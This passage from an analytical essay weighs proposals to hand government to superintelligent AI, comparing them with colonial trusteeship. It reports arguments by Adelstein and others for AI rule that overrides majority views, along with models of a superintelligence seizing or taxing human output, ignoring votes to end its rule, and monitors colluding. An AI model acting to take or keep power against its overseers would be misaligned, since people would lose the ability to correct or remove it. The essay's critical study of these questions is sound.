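The argument from virtue has the least evidence. Adelstein relies mainly on models' sensible answers to high-stakes questions, but the models have not yet held power, so how they would use it is untested. He accepts that their friendliness could be a façade, and he would not hand over government until alignment is solved, the problem of ensuring that AI systems really have the aims their makers intended.

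He does not want these systems simply to carry out the values people hold now. He compares three futures:

- In an optimal world, society follows the right moral values.
- In a compromise world, AI systems weigh the reasonable moral views as a parliament would. If half of humanity would hold a certain view after careful reflection, that view gets half the seats.
- In an unguided world, no moral view directs what happens, much as today.

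Adelstein guesses that the compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of the optimal one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. He expects reflective AI systems to reach the optimal world if there are objective moral truths and the compromise if there are none. If people keep control, he expects the unguided world. On his figures, keeping control would lose more than 99 per cent of the future's potential value if there are objective moral truths, and more than 90 per cent if there are none.

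Adelstein thinks the gaps are so large because the future depends on moral questions that philosophers have not settled. One is whether adding a slightly happy person makes the world better. A civilisation spread across many star systems could apply its answer on an enormous scale, and the best world on one view may be bad on another. He doubts that advice from AI would be enough, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He also points out that past societies routinely committed terrible wrongs, and says it would be suspicious if ours were the first that did not.

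The fractions are guesses, but much of the argument depends on them. Someone who thinks a free and peaceful human future would already achieve a good part of what is worth achieving has far less reason to take the risk.

Adelstein sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand over most critical decisions:

1. Alignment: there is strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives, either from consistent good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from research into their inner workings.
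2. Philosophical aptitude: they look for moral truth, sometimes disagree with people and change their minds when they should. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish this.
3. No lock-in: they stay willing to revise their values.
4. Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which he says is not true of current models.
5. Intelligence: their ability matches the decisions they take, and they show immense superiority before they take most of them.
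6. Testing: they have done well at lower stakes, such as running a company, and people have then spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

Philosophical aptitude looks the hardest to check because ethics has no agreed results to compare answers with, whereas a chess program's strength can be measured by its wins. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could even recognise a system that was better at philosophy than they are. One idea is to have AI systems design the tests, but Moorhouse doubted that such self-evaluation would work well enough. Adelstein thinks people will eventually manage to recognise such a system, and says that a somewhat improved Claude would be better than human rule even if they don't.

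### Whether handover would disenfranchise people

Adelstein gives three replies to the objection that people should oppose rule by AI for the same reason they should oppose a benevolent dictator.

One argument is that human control would shut out far more beings than handover would. He expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital minds, AI systems that can feel and have their own interests. If they have no political rights, humans may neglect or mistreat them on a huge scale. If they get the vote, they will eventually outnumber human voters and make nearly all the decisions. Extending rights in the ordinary way could therefore lead to handover, and he thinks the only way to prevent this in a world with very many digital minds is to deny them the vote.

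This reply is strong against anyone who would deny such minds all protection. But laws can protect beings from cruelty without giving them a majority in parliament, as they do for foreigners and children. People could also partly choose how many digital minds to create, and minds that a company can copy by the million raise problems for "one person, one vote" that no earlier extension of the franchise did.

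He also proposes a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they want. But humans would have to trust the AI systems to keep the bargain, even where humans still made the decisions.

Adelstein's last reply is that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Hardly anyone objects to denying children the vote, or thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives. Adelstein finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, a position that Arneson defends at greater length. Even if participation matters in itself, Adelstein thinks the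 stakes outweigh it, because handing government to AI could benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say.

The comparison with representatives is the weakest part of the argument, since voters can dismiss them at the next election. Adelstein partly allows for this by proposing that, if handover comes early, humans should have a legal process for taking power back, something like a constitutional convention. He does not think human control is obviously the safer starting point, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. But people who keep power can still hand it over later, whereas they could recover it from a superintelligence only if it let them.

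He thinks humans should keep the final word, with AI as their adviser, only temporarily. He argues that giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would only make Carlsen play worse. The example works because both players want to win the same game. In politics, people disagree about what counts as winning, and a veto lets them refuse a goal they do not share.

Adelstein takes seriously the danger that a company or government could build the ruling AI to serve its own interests. He suggests having an international project build it instead, or requiring the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan before it takes effect.

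### Alexander and the state as a service

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following in Silicon Valley, attacked opponents of handing government to AI in an essay called "Against Against Handover". He treats the state as a provider of services. On this view, people should want whichever provider does the job best, human or not. He therefore calls resistance to handover a form of nationalism.

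The charge doesn't fit someone who objects to any ruler that people cannot remove, since that person would object to a human dictator too. It fits only someone whose sole complaint is that the ruler is not human. The service comparison is weak for a similar reason, because customers can safely ignore how a phone company makes its decisions largely because they can leave if it treats them badly.

Alexander sets out five proposals, from weakest to strongest, and calls the fifth "God". In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, "I'd rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People could simply ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo thinks he favours this version, though she isn't certain.

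The case for handing over government depends heavily on people having satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned. Adelstein would base that judgement on six tests and a long trial period. Anyone who grants that the AI is good and knows best will find it hard to answer Alexander's question of why people would still want to overrule it. Critics argue either that people could never know this about an AI or that it would not be enough to justify letting it govern.

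### A friendly master

Three years before the dispute became public, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that benevolence would not be enough. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Researchers worried about superintelligence had mostly asked how to make it friendly. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He applies Pettit's theory of freedom, which holds that people subject to unchecked power are unfree even when its holder uses it well.

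He considers the objection that a friendly AI would interfere with people only in their own interests, and so would not hold arbitrary power over them. He answers that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it and, in the end, stop it. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. But writers on superintelligence assume that such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why its friendliness seems so important.

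A defender could then suppose that the system will never want to act against people. Sparrow says that even then, people would not be free unless the system were unable to act against them, perhaps because its design made the desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with that limit would be a real agent. He also warns that permanently fixing its motives risks locking in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

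Sparrow objects to people placing their trust in a superintelligence, even if they still make the decisions. On his account, one that faithfully carried out every human instruction would still be humanity's master if it could stop obeying whenever it chose. His argument therefore also applies to companies that promise human control over a superintelligence, unless they can show that the control would survive the system's resistance. He concludes that people have strong reason to halt the research if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, but he allows that in some circumstances they should agree to become AI's pets.

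That last concession matters because Adelstein and Redwood Research both think the circumstances may arise. If human rule carried a high risk of extinction, someone could accept everything Sparrow says about freedom and still choose rule by AI. But they would be sacrificing freedom to reduce that risk, whereas Adelstein presents AI rule as an improvement.

### Consent, and the lack of another plan

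Teslo, who writes about science and policy, published her essay three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She found that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her that it was not his preference, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence exists and was more afraid that everyone might die.

She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. People would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another once machines had permanently taken over their work, and complains that supporters rarely describe in detail how a handover would happen.

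Her point about consent exposes a gap in Adelstein's six conditions, which all describe the AI systems and do not require the people affected to agree. Some of the routes he prefers would involve agreement, such as electing an AI president or passing a law that gives digital minds the vote. But he favours handover partly because the AI systems would do things that most people oppose, so he cannot easily make it depend on the public's continuing approval.

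In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, challenges opponents of handover. He says that every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope that someone, perhaps with help from wiser AI systems, will find a solution.

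His best example comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, who wants people to stay in charge by using AI systems to monitor other ones. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak says this will not succeed on the current path. As Mowshowitz points out, it would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

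Mowshowitz is not defending handover, and he would like somebody to find a better plan. If he is right, opponents who also want superintelligence have not explained how people would keep control of it. Their best reply is that the competition that makes it hard to keep decisions in human hands would also make it hard for supporters of handover to wait until six conditions are met. Adelstein expects even a gradual handover to include deliberate choices, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system, and people could check the conditions then. By then, though, they might already depend on the systems too heavily to refuse.

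### The quarrel of November 2026

The argument reached the heads of the AI companies on 25 November, when the news site Axios published Madison Mills's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). People familiar with discussions inside Anthropic told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often called for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

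Mills contrasted this with statements from rival companies. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Neither man named Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it was extremely common in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not everyone who expected it thought it would be good.

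The report also collected Amodei's remarks. In a February 2026 interview he favoured leaving "life-critical" decisions to AI, though he said society would need time to get used to this. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans, and described a possible economy in which they distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

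Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that a faster government is no reason to give up self-determination.

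Amodei also said that the report had confused governing a society with completing a task. He opposes letting AI govern, but his view on tasks is mixed. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), quotes his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish, where he thinks more autonomy is often desirable and will save many lives. He would slow or stop some uses, including those that severely disrupt jobs and those in which AI builds more powerful AI without enough human supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him.

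Most of the remarks Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction, because driving a car and running a laboratory are tasks. An economy in which AI systems decide what to reward comes closer to government, though Amodei offered it only as a possibility. Autonomous weapons are harder to place, since states normally keep the decision to use lethal force for themselves. The distinction also concerns decisions more than trust. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September. Writing code is a task, but a company that leaves nearly all of it to one system relies heavily on that system's good behaviour.

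Observers disagreed about whether to believe him. The Straits Times pointed out that his post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its story. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 Anthropic slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

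Amodei's denial and the Axios report can both be true, because he spoke for himself and the report was largely about some of his employees. His public statements are better evidence of his own position than anonymous accounts of what his colleagues think. They are weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if its systems became much more capable than people and a rival was close behind.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely raises the separate objection that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that can replace people, and that nobody would if they had the chance. This criticism applies equally to Altman and Wang, whose companies are making the same attempt.

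Williams says that handover is extremely unpopular with the public, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. He may well be right about the public, but the polls in Castro's report don't measure opinion on handover. A survey by the University of Southern California's Annenberg school, released in November, found broad support for more oversight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier in the year, 57 per cent of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. Their opposition may have had more to do with bills than with who should govern, since 77 per cent worried that such centres would raise electricity costs.

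## Does the case for AI rule repeat the trusteeship argument?

Dario Amodei used the vocabulary of the argument over empire, intentionally or not, when he wrote that people should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency. Other writers openly compare AI with colonial rule, but most have conquest in mind, and liken a superintelligence to Cortés in Mexico or to the East India Company as it grew from a trading firm into a government. Online arguments about benevolent AI come closer to trusteeship when they discuss the Sentinelese, a people on a small island in the Bay of Bengal whom Indian law protects from visitors. Some participants think a kind superintelligence might leave humanity alone in the same way. Others would want it to intervene, and think the Sentinelese too would be better off living more like everyone else, even if people call that colonialism.

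None of these writers examines the trusteeship argument premise by premise, so the comparison below is new analysis except where it names a source. Self-determination belongs to peoples, and whether humanity, which has no common government, is a people in that sense is an open question. So is whether an AI that people built and gave human values would be an alien ruler, because Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, compares one kind of handover to the way each generation leaves the world to the next.

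### A gap that could be real

Colonial governments said that Indians, Africans and Filipinos could not govern themselves. The claim was largely false and usually rested on ideas about race. A gap in ability between people and advanced AI could be real, and people could measure at least part of it by testing both on the same problems. A system that read every report in every ministry overnight would be closer than any human to the all-seeing monarch Mill thought unlikely. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a similar point about Robert Dahl's doubt that any group of guardians could know enough to rule. A superintelligence might know enough, and opponents of guardianship would then need a different argument.

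Some anticolonial arguments do depend on the colonial claim being false. Naoroji's demand for Indian officials assumed that Indians could do the work, and Campbell-Bannerman said that the Unionists' own reforms treated the Irish as competent. Arguments like these would fail if people could not govern themselves in a world with superintelligence. Fanon's complaint about doctors who spoke pidgin to black patients also depends partly on the claim being false. The doctors insulted their patients because they ranked them below other adults for no good reason, and it would not be an insult to explain a difficult diagnosis in simple words.

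Gandhi's claim that every nation is fit to manage its own affairs and Nkrumah's defence of the right to misgovern still apply, since neither depends on a nation governing as well as the British. The objection to letting an interested party judge readiness for self-government also applies, because even a true finding needs checking when the judge gains from it.

The capacity premise, that a people cannot govern itself well, is also harder to establish for AI than the gap in ability between AI and humans suggests. The arrival of a better governor doesn't make the premise true. If a superintelligence appeared tomorrow, Norwegians would be as good at running Norway as they are today. Most of Adelstein's argument is that AI systems would decide better than people, which supports the benefit premise rather than the capacity premise.

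His argument about speed does bear on capacity, because people who govern themselves tolerably now might be unable to keep up with much faster change. Article 22 of the League Covenant similarly attributed some peoples' inability to govern themselves to "the strenuous conditions of the modern world". European powers had done much to create those conditions in Africa, as Leonard Woolf complained, and AI companies would likewise have created the pace of change that made human government inadequate.

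People can be unable to govern themselves even if somebody else caused the incapacity. But whoever caused it has a weak claim to govern them, and the first question should be whether the cause can be stopped. Africans in 1919 could not make the European powers leave, whereas governments in 2026 may still be able to slow AI development, though only by acting together.

A claim isn't reliable just because someone could measure it. Rost describes COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges continue using the scores, with written warnings about their limits. Researchers later found that the program predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. COMPAS is a simple statistical tool, so its failure doesn't show what advanced systems can do.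 But researchers could check its predictions against whether defendants reoffended, while no later event will settle how much growth a country should give up for equality.

### Whose good the ruler would serve

Naoroji charged that British rule spent India's money on Britain. An AI ruler would have no relatives seeking civil service posts and would draw no pension. If it were truly aligned, it might want nothing for itself. This could not be said of any empire, so on this point the case for AI rule is better than the case for trusteeship.

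The companies and governments that build such systems do have interests, and Adelstein accepts that they might try to make the ruling AI serve them. Under his essay in Forethought's newsletter, a reader objected that anyone able to rewrite the AI would capture every institution at once. Adelstein answered that he favours handover only to wise and virtuous systems. The reader replied that virtue would not help, because a company could build a virtuous system to encourage the handover and then change the system.

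The reader's argument is the stronger one. A British minister who wanted to plunder India needed thousands of officials to do it, and some of them would have refused or told the newspapers. If one AI system ran every department, a single secret update could change them all. Adelstein's safeguards, such as an international project, would make this harder, but they would have to keep working for as long as the AI ruled.

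Adelstein also wants the AI to weigh the interests of digital minds alongside those of humans. He cites an estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more of them than humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. Lugard likewise named two beneficiaries, arguing that Britain held tropical Africa for Africans and for the rest of the world. Digital minds may deserve this concern, but a ruler allowed to trade humanity's interests against those of a far larger group is not a trustee for humanity.

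A further difficulty is who decides what is good for people. Colonial officials often said that their subjects would thank them later. Adelstein expects the best future to look strange to people now, and argues that they have reason to want whatever they would want if they knew more and thought harder. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass, he says, has reason to put it down even if he doesn't know about the poison. The example works because the warning serves the drinker's existing aim of staying alive. It gives much less support to an adviser who thinks that people's aims themselves should change.

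### A ruler who only wants revenue

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even if alignment fails and a superintelligence cares nothing for people, it might still treat them tolerably out of self-interest. He adapts the economist Mancur Olson's theory that a ruler who expects to stay in power takes only part of what his subjects produce, so that they keep producing.

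In Thompson's model a superintelligence wants zinc, people produce it, and they can neither punish the system nor escape. It can seize everything in the first year and get an amount S. People then lose most of their reason to work, so it gets only a small amount s in each later year. Or it can tax them and get T every year, where T lies between s and S. How much it cares about the future is a number δ between 0 and 1, the present value of one unit of zinc that arrives next year. The two policies are then worth:

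- seizure: S + δs/(1 − δ)
- taxation: T/(1 − δ)

Taxation is at least as good as seizure for the superintelligence when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. The left side is the discounted output that seizure would destroy, and the right side is the immediate gain from seizing rather than taxing. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the superintelligence taxes as long as δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects it to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies ahead of it.

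In the model, people do better if they can move to a rival superintelligence that takes less, because each system must then limit its demands or lose its producers. Similarly, many people left French Upper Volta for the British Gold Coast between the world wars to escape forced labour. Thompson thinks that even a ruler without rivals might bind itself to a fixed tax or a fair legal procedure, because people produce more when they feel secure.

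He admits that this promises little, since by the same reasoning a patient slave owner would give his slaves health care and education if that raised their output. Mill had called a country run for the profit of its foreign rulers a human-cattle farm, and a good farmer looks after his cattle. The model also makes the colonial record harder to interpret, because one would expect both a conscientious trustee and a patient tax collector to build railways, set up courts and end slave-raiding. They would differ in how they treat people who produce nothing, such as the old, the incurably ill and the victims of a famine.

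The model leaves out the possibility that the superintelligence could clear people away and give their land and electricity to machines, for a yearly return greater than T. Patience would then make things worse for people, because a ruler who cares about the distant future will accept a large loss now for a permanently higher return. Thompson argues that even a system better than people at everything would leave them the simple work, so that it could spend its own time on harder problems. That gives it a reason to trade with people, but not to let them keep land that would produce more without them. In Nigeria, Britain wanted palm oil that Africans grew, and most of these farmers kept their farms. In Australia, settlers mainly wanted the land, and Aboriginal people lost nearly all of it and a large part of their population.

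### Catching up, or getting power back

Colonial trustees promised that their rule would end when their subjects had learned to govern themselves. They seldom set a date and often did little teaching, but their subjects could invoke the promise against them. Most proposals to hand over control to AI contain no such promise. Adelstein says that human decision-making has improved a great deal but may not improve enough before the future is set. He thinks people are unlikely to stay involved in the most important decisions in the long run.

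This is more honest than much of what colonial governments said, but it makes the argument weaker by trusteeship's own standards, since even Mill defended despotism only as a temporary means.

Some opponents of handing rule to AI think people could catch up with it. They say individuals could become much wiser and humanity has hardly begun to organise itself well, so it should make those improvements first and then decide whether it wants an AI ruler. Supporters reply that biology and international institutions change far more slowly than AI does. They are probably right about that, but the opponents' plan only requires people to become good enough to make the choice, even if AI stays ahead.

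Some AI safety researchers have proposed an arrangement closer to tutelage. They think AI systems put in charge during an emergency might return decisions to people once the danger had passed. Until then, the systems would keep to limited and cautious aims. They might slow research and spend much of their time asking people what they value, leaving questions such as the settlement of space for later. People should therefore keep their parliaments and ministries going, so that they can take decisions back.

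The Roman dictator is a closer precedent here than the colonial governor. Rost cites Cincinnatus, whom the Romans appointed dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it within sixteen days and resigned. A dictator could serve for at most six months and was supposed to preserve the constitution. Rost thinks the office worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, lived among Romans who expected him to step down, and could suffer if he refused. None of this need be true of a superintelligence, so people would have to rely on its willingness to resign.

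Officials would lose their competence under AI rule even if their ministries stayed open. An official who has spent twenty years approving an AI system's budgets has never had to draw one up, choose what to cut and face the consequences. The skill would fade unnoticed because the budgets would be good. Mill feared that a good despot would have this effect on his subjects. The AI's success would itself make people less ready to take over. The remedy would be to leave people some hard decisions throughout the period of AI rule, and accept that they would sometimes decide worse than the AI.

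On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people should be able to take back control from AI or should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to hear the Sirens safely. Odysseus chose to be tied, but his own crew held the rope and released him once the ship had passed the island. In a permanent handover to AI, humans would not control the restraint, and it would never end.

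### What a ruler would need from people

Rost examines accountability through a legal theory that treats government as a trust. Under this theory, the governed need not have chosen their ruler, but the arrangement must be revocable and they must be able to judge how well it is working. A very large gap in ability threatens both conditions.

He uses central banks to explain why. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but a parliament can still question its governor, and the government can decline to reappoint him. Each check works even when another is weak, but all of them depend on overseers who can judge for themselves how the bank is doing. If a ruler is so far ahead of its overseers that none of them can judge its performance, published reasons, hearings and penalties all fail. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better research tools might reveal, from reasoning that no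 human mind could follow even with full access. He thinks several AI systems that check one another might help with some of these problems. People would then depend on the systems not to collude, much as Indians depended on Parliament to police the East India Company.

Colonial subjects also had weak formal checks on their rulers. But they had another source of power because, as Gandhi saw, the rulers could not govern without their work.

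Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could remove this kind of power without any system seizing control. In their account, economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. The changes also reinforce one another, since a company that replaces its workers can spend the savings on influencing laws and public opinion. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because the designers would face the same pressures as everyone else.

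If this is right, AI rule would differ from colonial rule in not depending on its subjects' cooperation, and that difference would matter more than the ruler's intentions. If a government's machines grew the food, ran the power stations and policed the streets, a general strike would deprive it of nothing. Subjects who discovered that their benevolent ruler had changed could complain, but they could not weaken it by Gandhi's method of withdrawing cooperation.

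Oil states offer a partial test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are funded largely by oil and so need their citizens' work less. It calls for a tax on AI to be in place before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has spent a lot of oil money on schools, hospitals and public jobs. But Saudis have very little say in how their country is run. A state that doesn't depend on its people can still govern them well without letting them govern themselves, but only for as long as the ruler wishes to.

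A defender of handover can point out that pensioners produce little and keep their property and rights, and argue that people could live the same way on legally protected shares and land. But the police officers and judges who protect pensioners are humans who expect to grow old, and pensioners vote. Neither fact would give a superintelligence a reason to enforce the law.

Thompson takes a more inventive answer from a study of producers and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. If a superintelligence has only one chance to rob people, they can produce barely enough to live on, so there is nothing worth stealing. To get more, it has to pay them in advance. This is non-cooperation in economic terms, and it has the same weak point, because it works only on a robber who wants what people make. If the system is too impatient to wait for the goods, it ignores them. If a system wants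 nothing from people but harms them in passing, Thompson suggests that they might pay it to stop, though they would still have to find something it wanted.

People have the most leverage before a handover to AI, while they still run the power stations, chip factories and armies. They could use it to get good terms, but they would need some way to enforce those terms after losing that leverage.

### A vote to hand over

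Colonial powers rarely asked for consent. A handover to AI could begin with a referendum and include a legal right to reverse the handover, as Adelstein proposes for an early one. That would be an improvement on colonial rule. It would answer Ypi's complaint about an association that one side imposes, at least for those who voted in favour. The AI could also reply to Estlund's question about what makes the expert the boss by saying that people chose it.

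Citizens who lose a national referendum can sometimes emigrate, but those who voted against a handover could not leave a system that governed the whole world. Another of Forethought's readers suggests that they would lose little, because most people have no real political power now and might have more control over their own lives under a benevolent ruler. That may be true of each person individually, but millions of people with little power of their own have removed governments by acting together. A handover would take that ability from everyone, including those who had voted to keep it.

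Later generations would not have voted on AI rule. They don't vote on the constitutions they inherit either, but they can usually amend them. Mill held in *On Liberty* that even a willing adult may not sell himself into slavery, because doing so would destroy the freedom that gives others a reason to respect his choices. A generation that irrevocably gave up self-government would give up its descendants' freedom as well as its own.

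Much therefore depends on whether people could really withdraw their consent. Newfoundland's legislature suspended itself in 1933 on the understanding that self-government would return, at the people's request, once the island could support itself financially. Britain kept its word and held a vote in 1948, but it greatly influenced the result by putting union with Canada on the ballot after the island's elected convention had voted to leave it off. Union won with 52 per cent.

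An AI ruler could influence the result more without breaking any rule. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote because deciding is tiring, and argues that citizens who have lost their autonomy cannot vote freely. Such people might renew the AI's mandate every ten years by a large majority. Rost adds that voters might expand the AI's powers one field at a time because it had done well in the last one. Each step would be lawful and perhaps sensible, but together they could leave elected governments with little to do.

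The electorate might change too, if digital minds got the vote as Adelstein suggests. They could then outvote humans who unanimously wanted to reverse the handover. Excluding them from that vote would deny them the political rights that were supposed to justify the handover.

A vote to take power back would work only if the AI obeyed it. If the AI could choose not to, people would still depend on its goodwill, like the slave of Pettit's kind master.

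| Premise | Colonial case | AI case | Objections that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Largely false and racial, and rulers had often helped to cause the disorder they cited | The gap could be real and partly measurable, but people might still govern themselves tolerably | A claim to self-government does not depend on being the best governor. Interested parties should not judge readiness. Proof that subjects are as able as their rulers may not carry over. |
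| Benefit | Trustees also served their own treasuries, settlers and traders | An aligned system might want nothing for itself, but its makers might, and it might also serve digital minds | The ruler may serve other interests, and it decides what counts as the people's good |
| Tutelage | Rulers promised an end, seldom set a date and often taught little | Most proposals expect no catching up, though some would hand power back | People lose the ability to govern while someone else does it for them |
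| Accountability | Outside supervision was weak, but rulers needed their subjects' labour and cooperation | Overseers may be unable to judge the ruler, and it may need nothing from people | Unchecked power is domination even when the ruler is kind. Non-cooperation may no longer work as a remedy. |
| Consent (needed if the people are to authorise the rule) | Rulers rarely asked for it | People could vote for handover and keep a legal right to reverse it | Dissenters and later generations have not agreed, and the ruler may shape or ignore a vote to end its rule |
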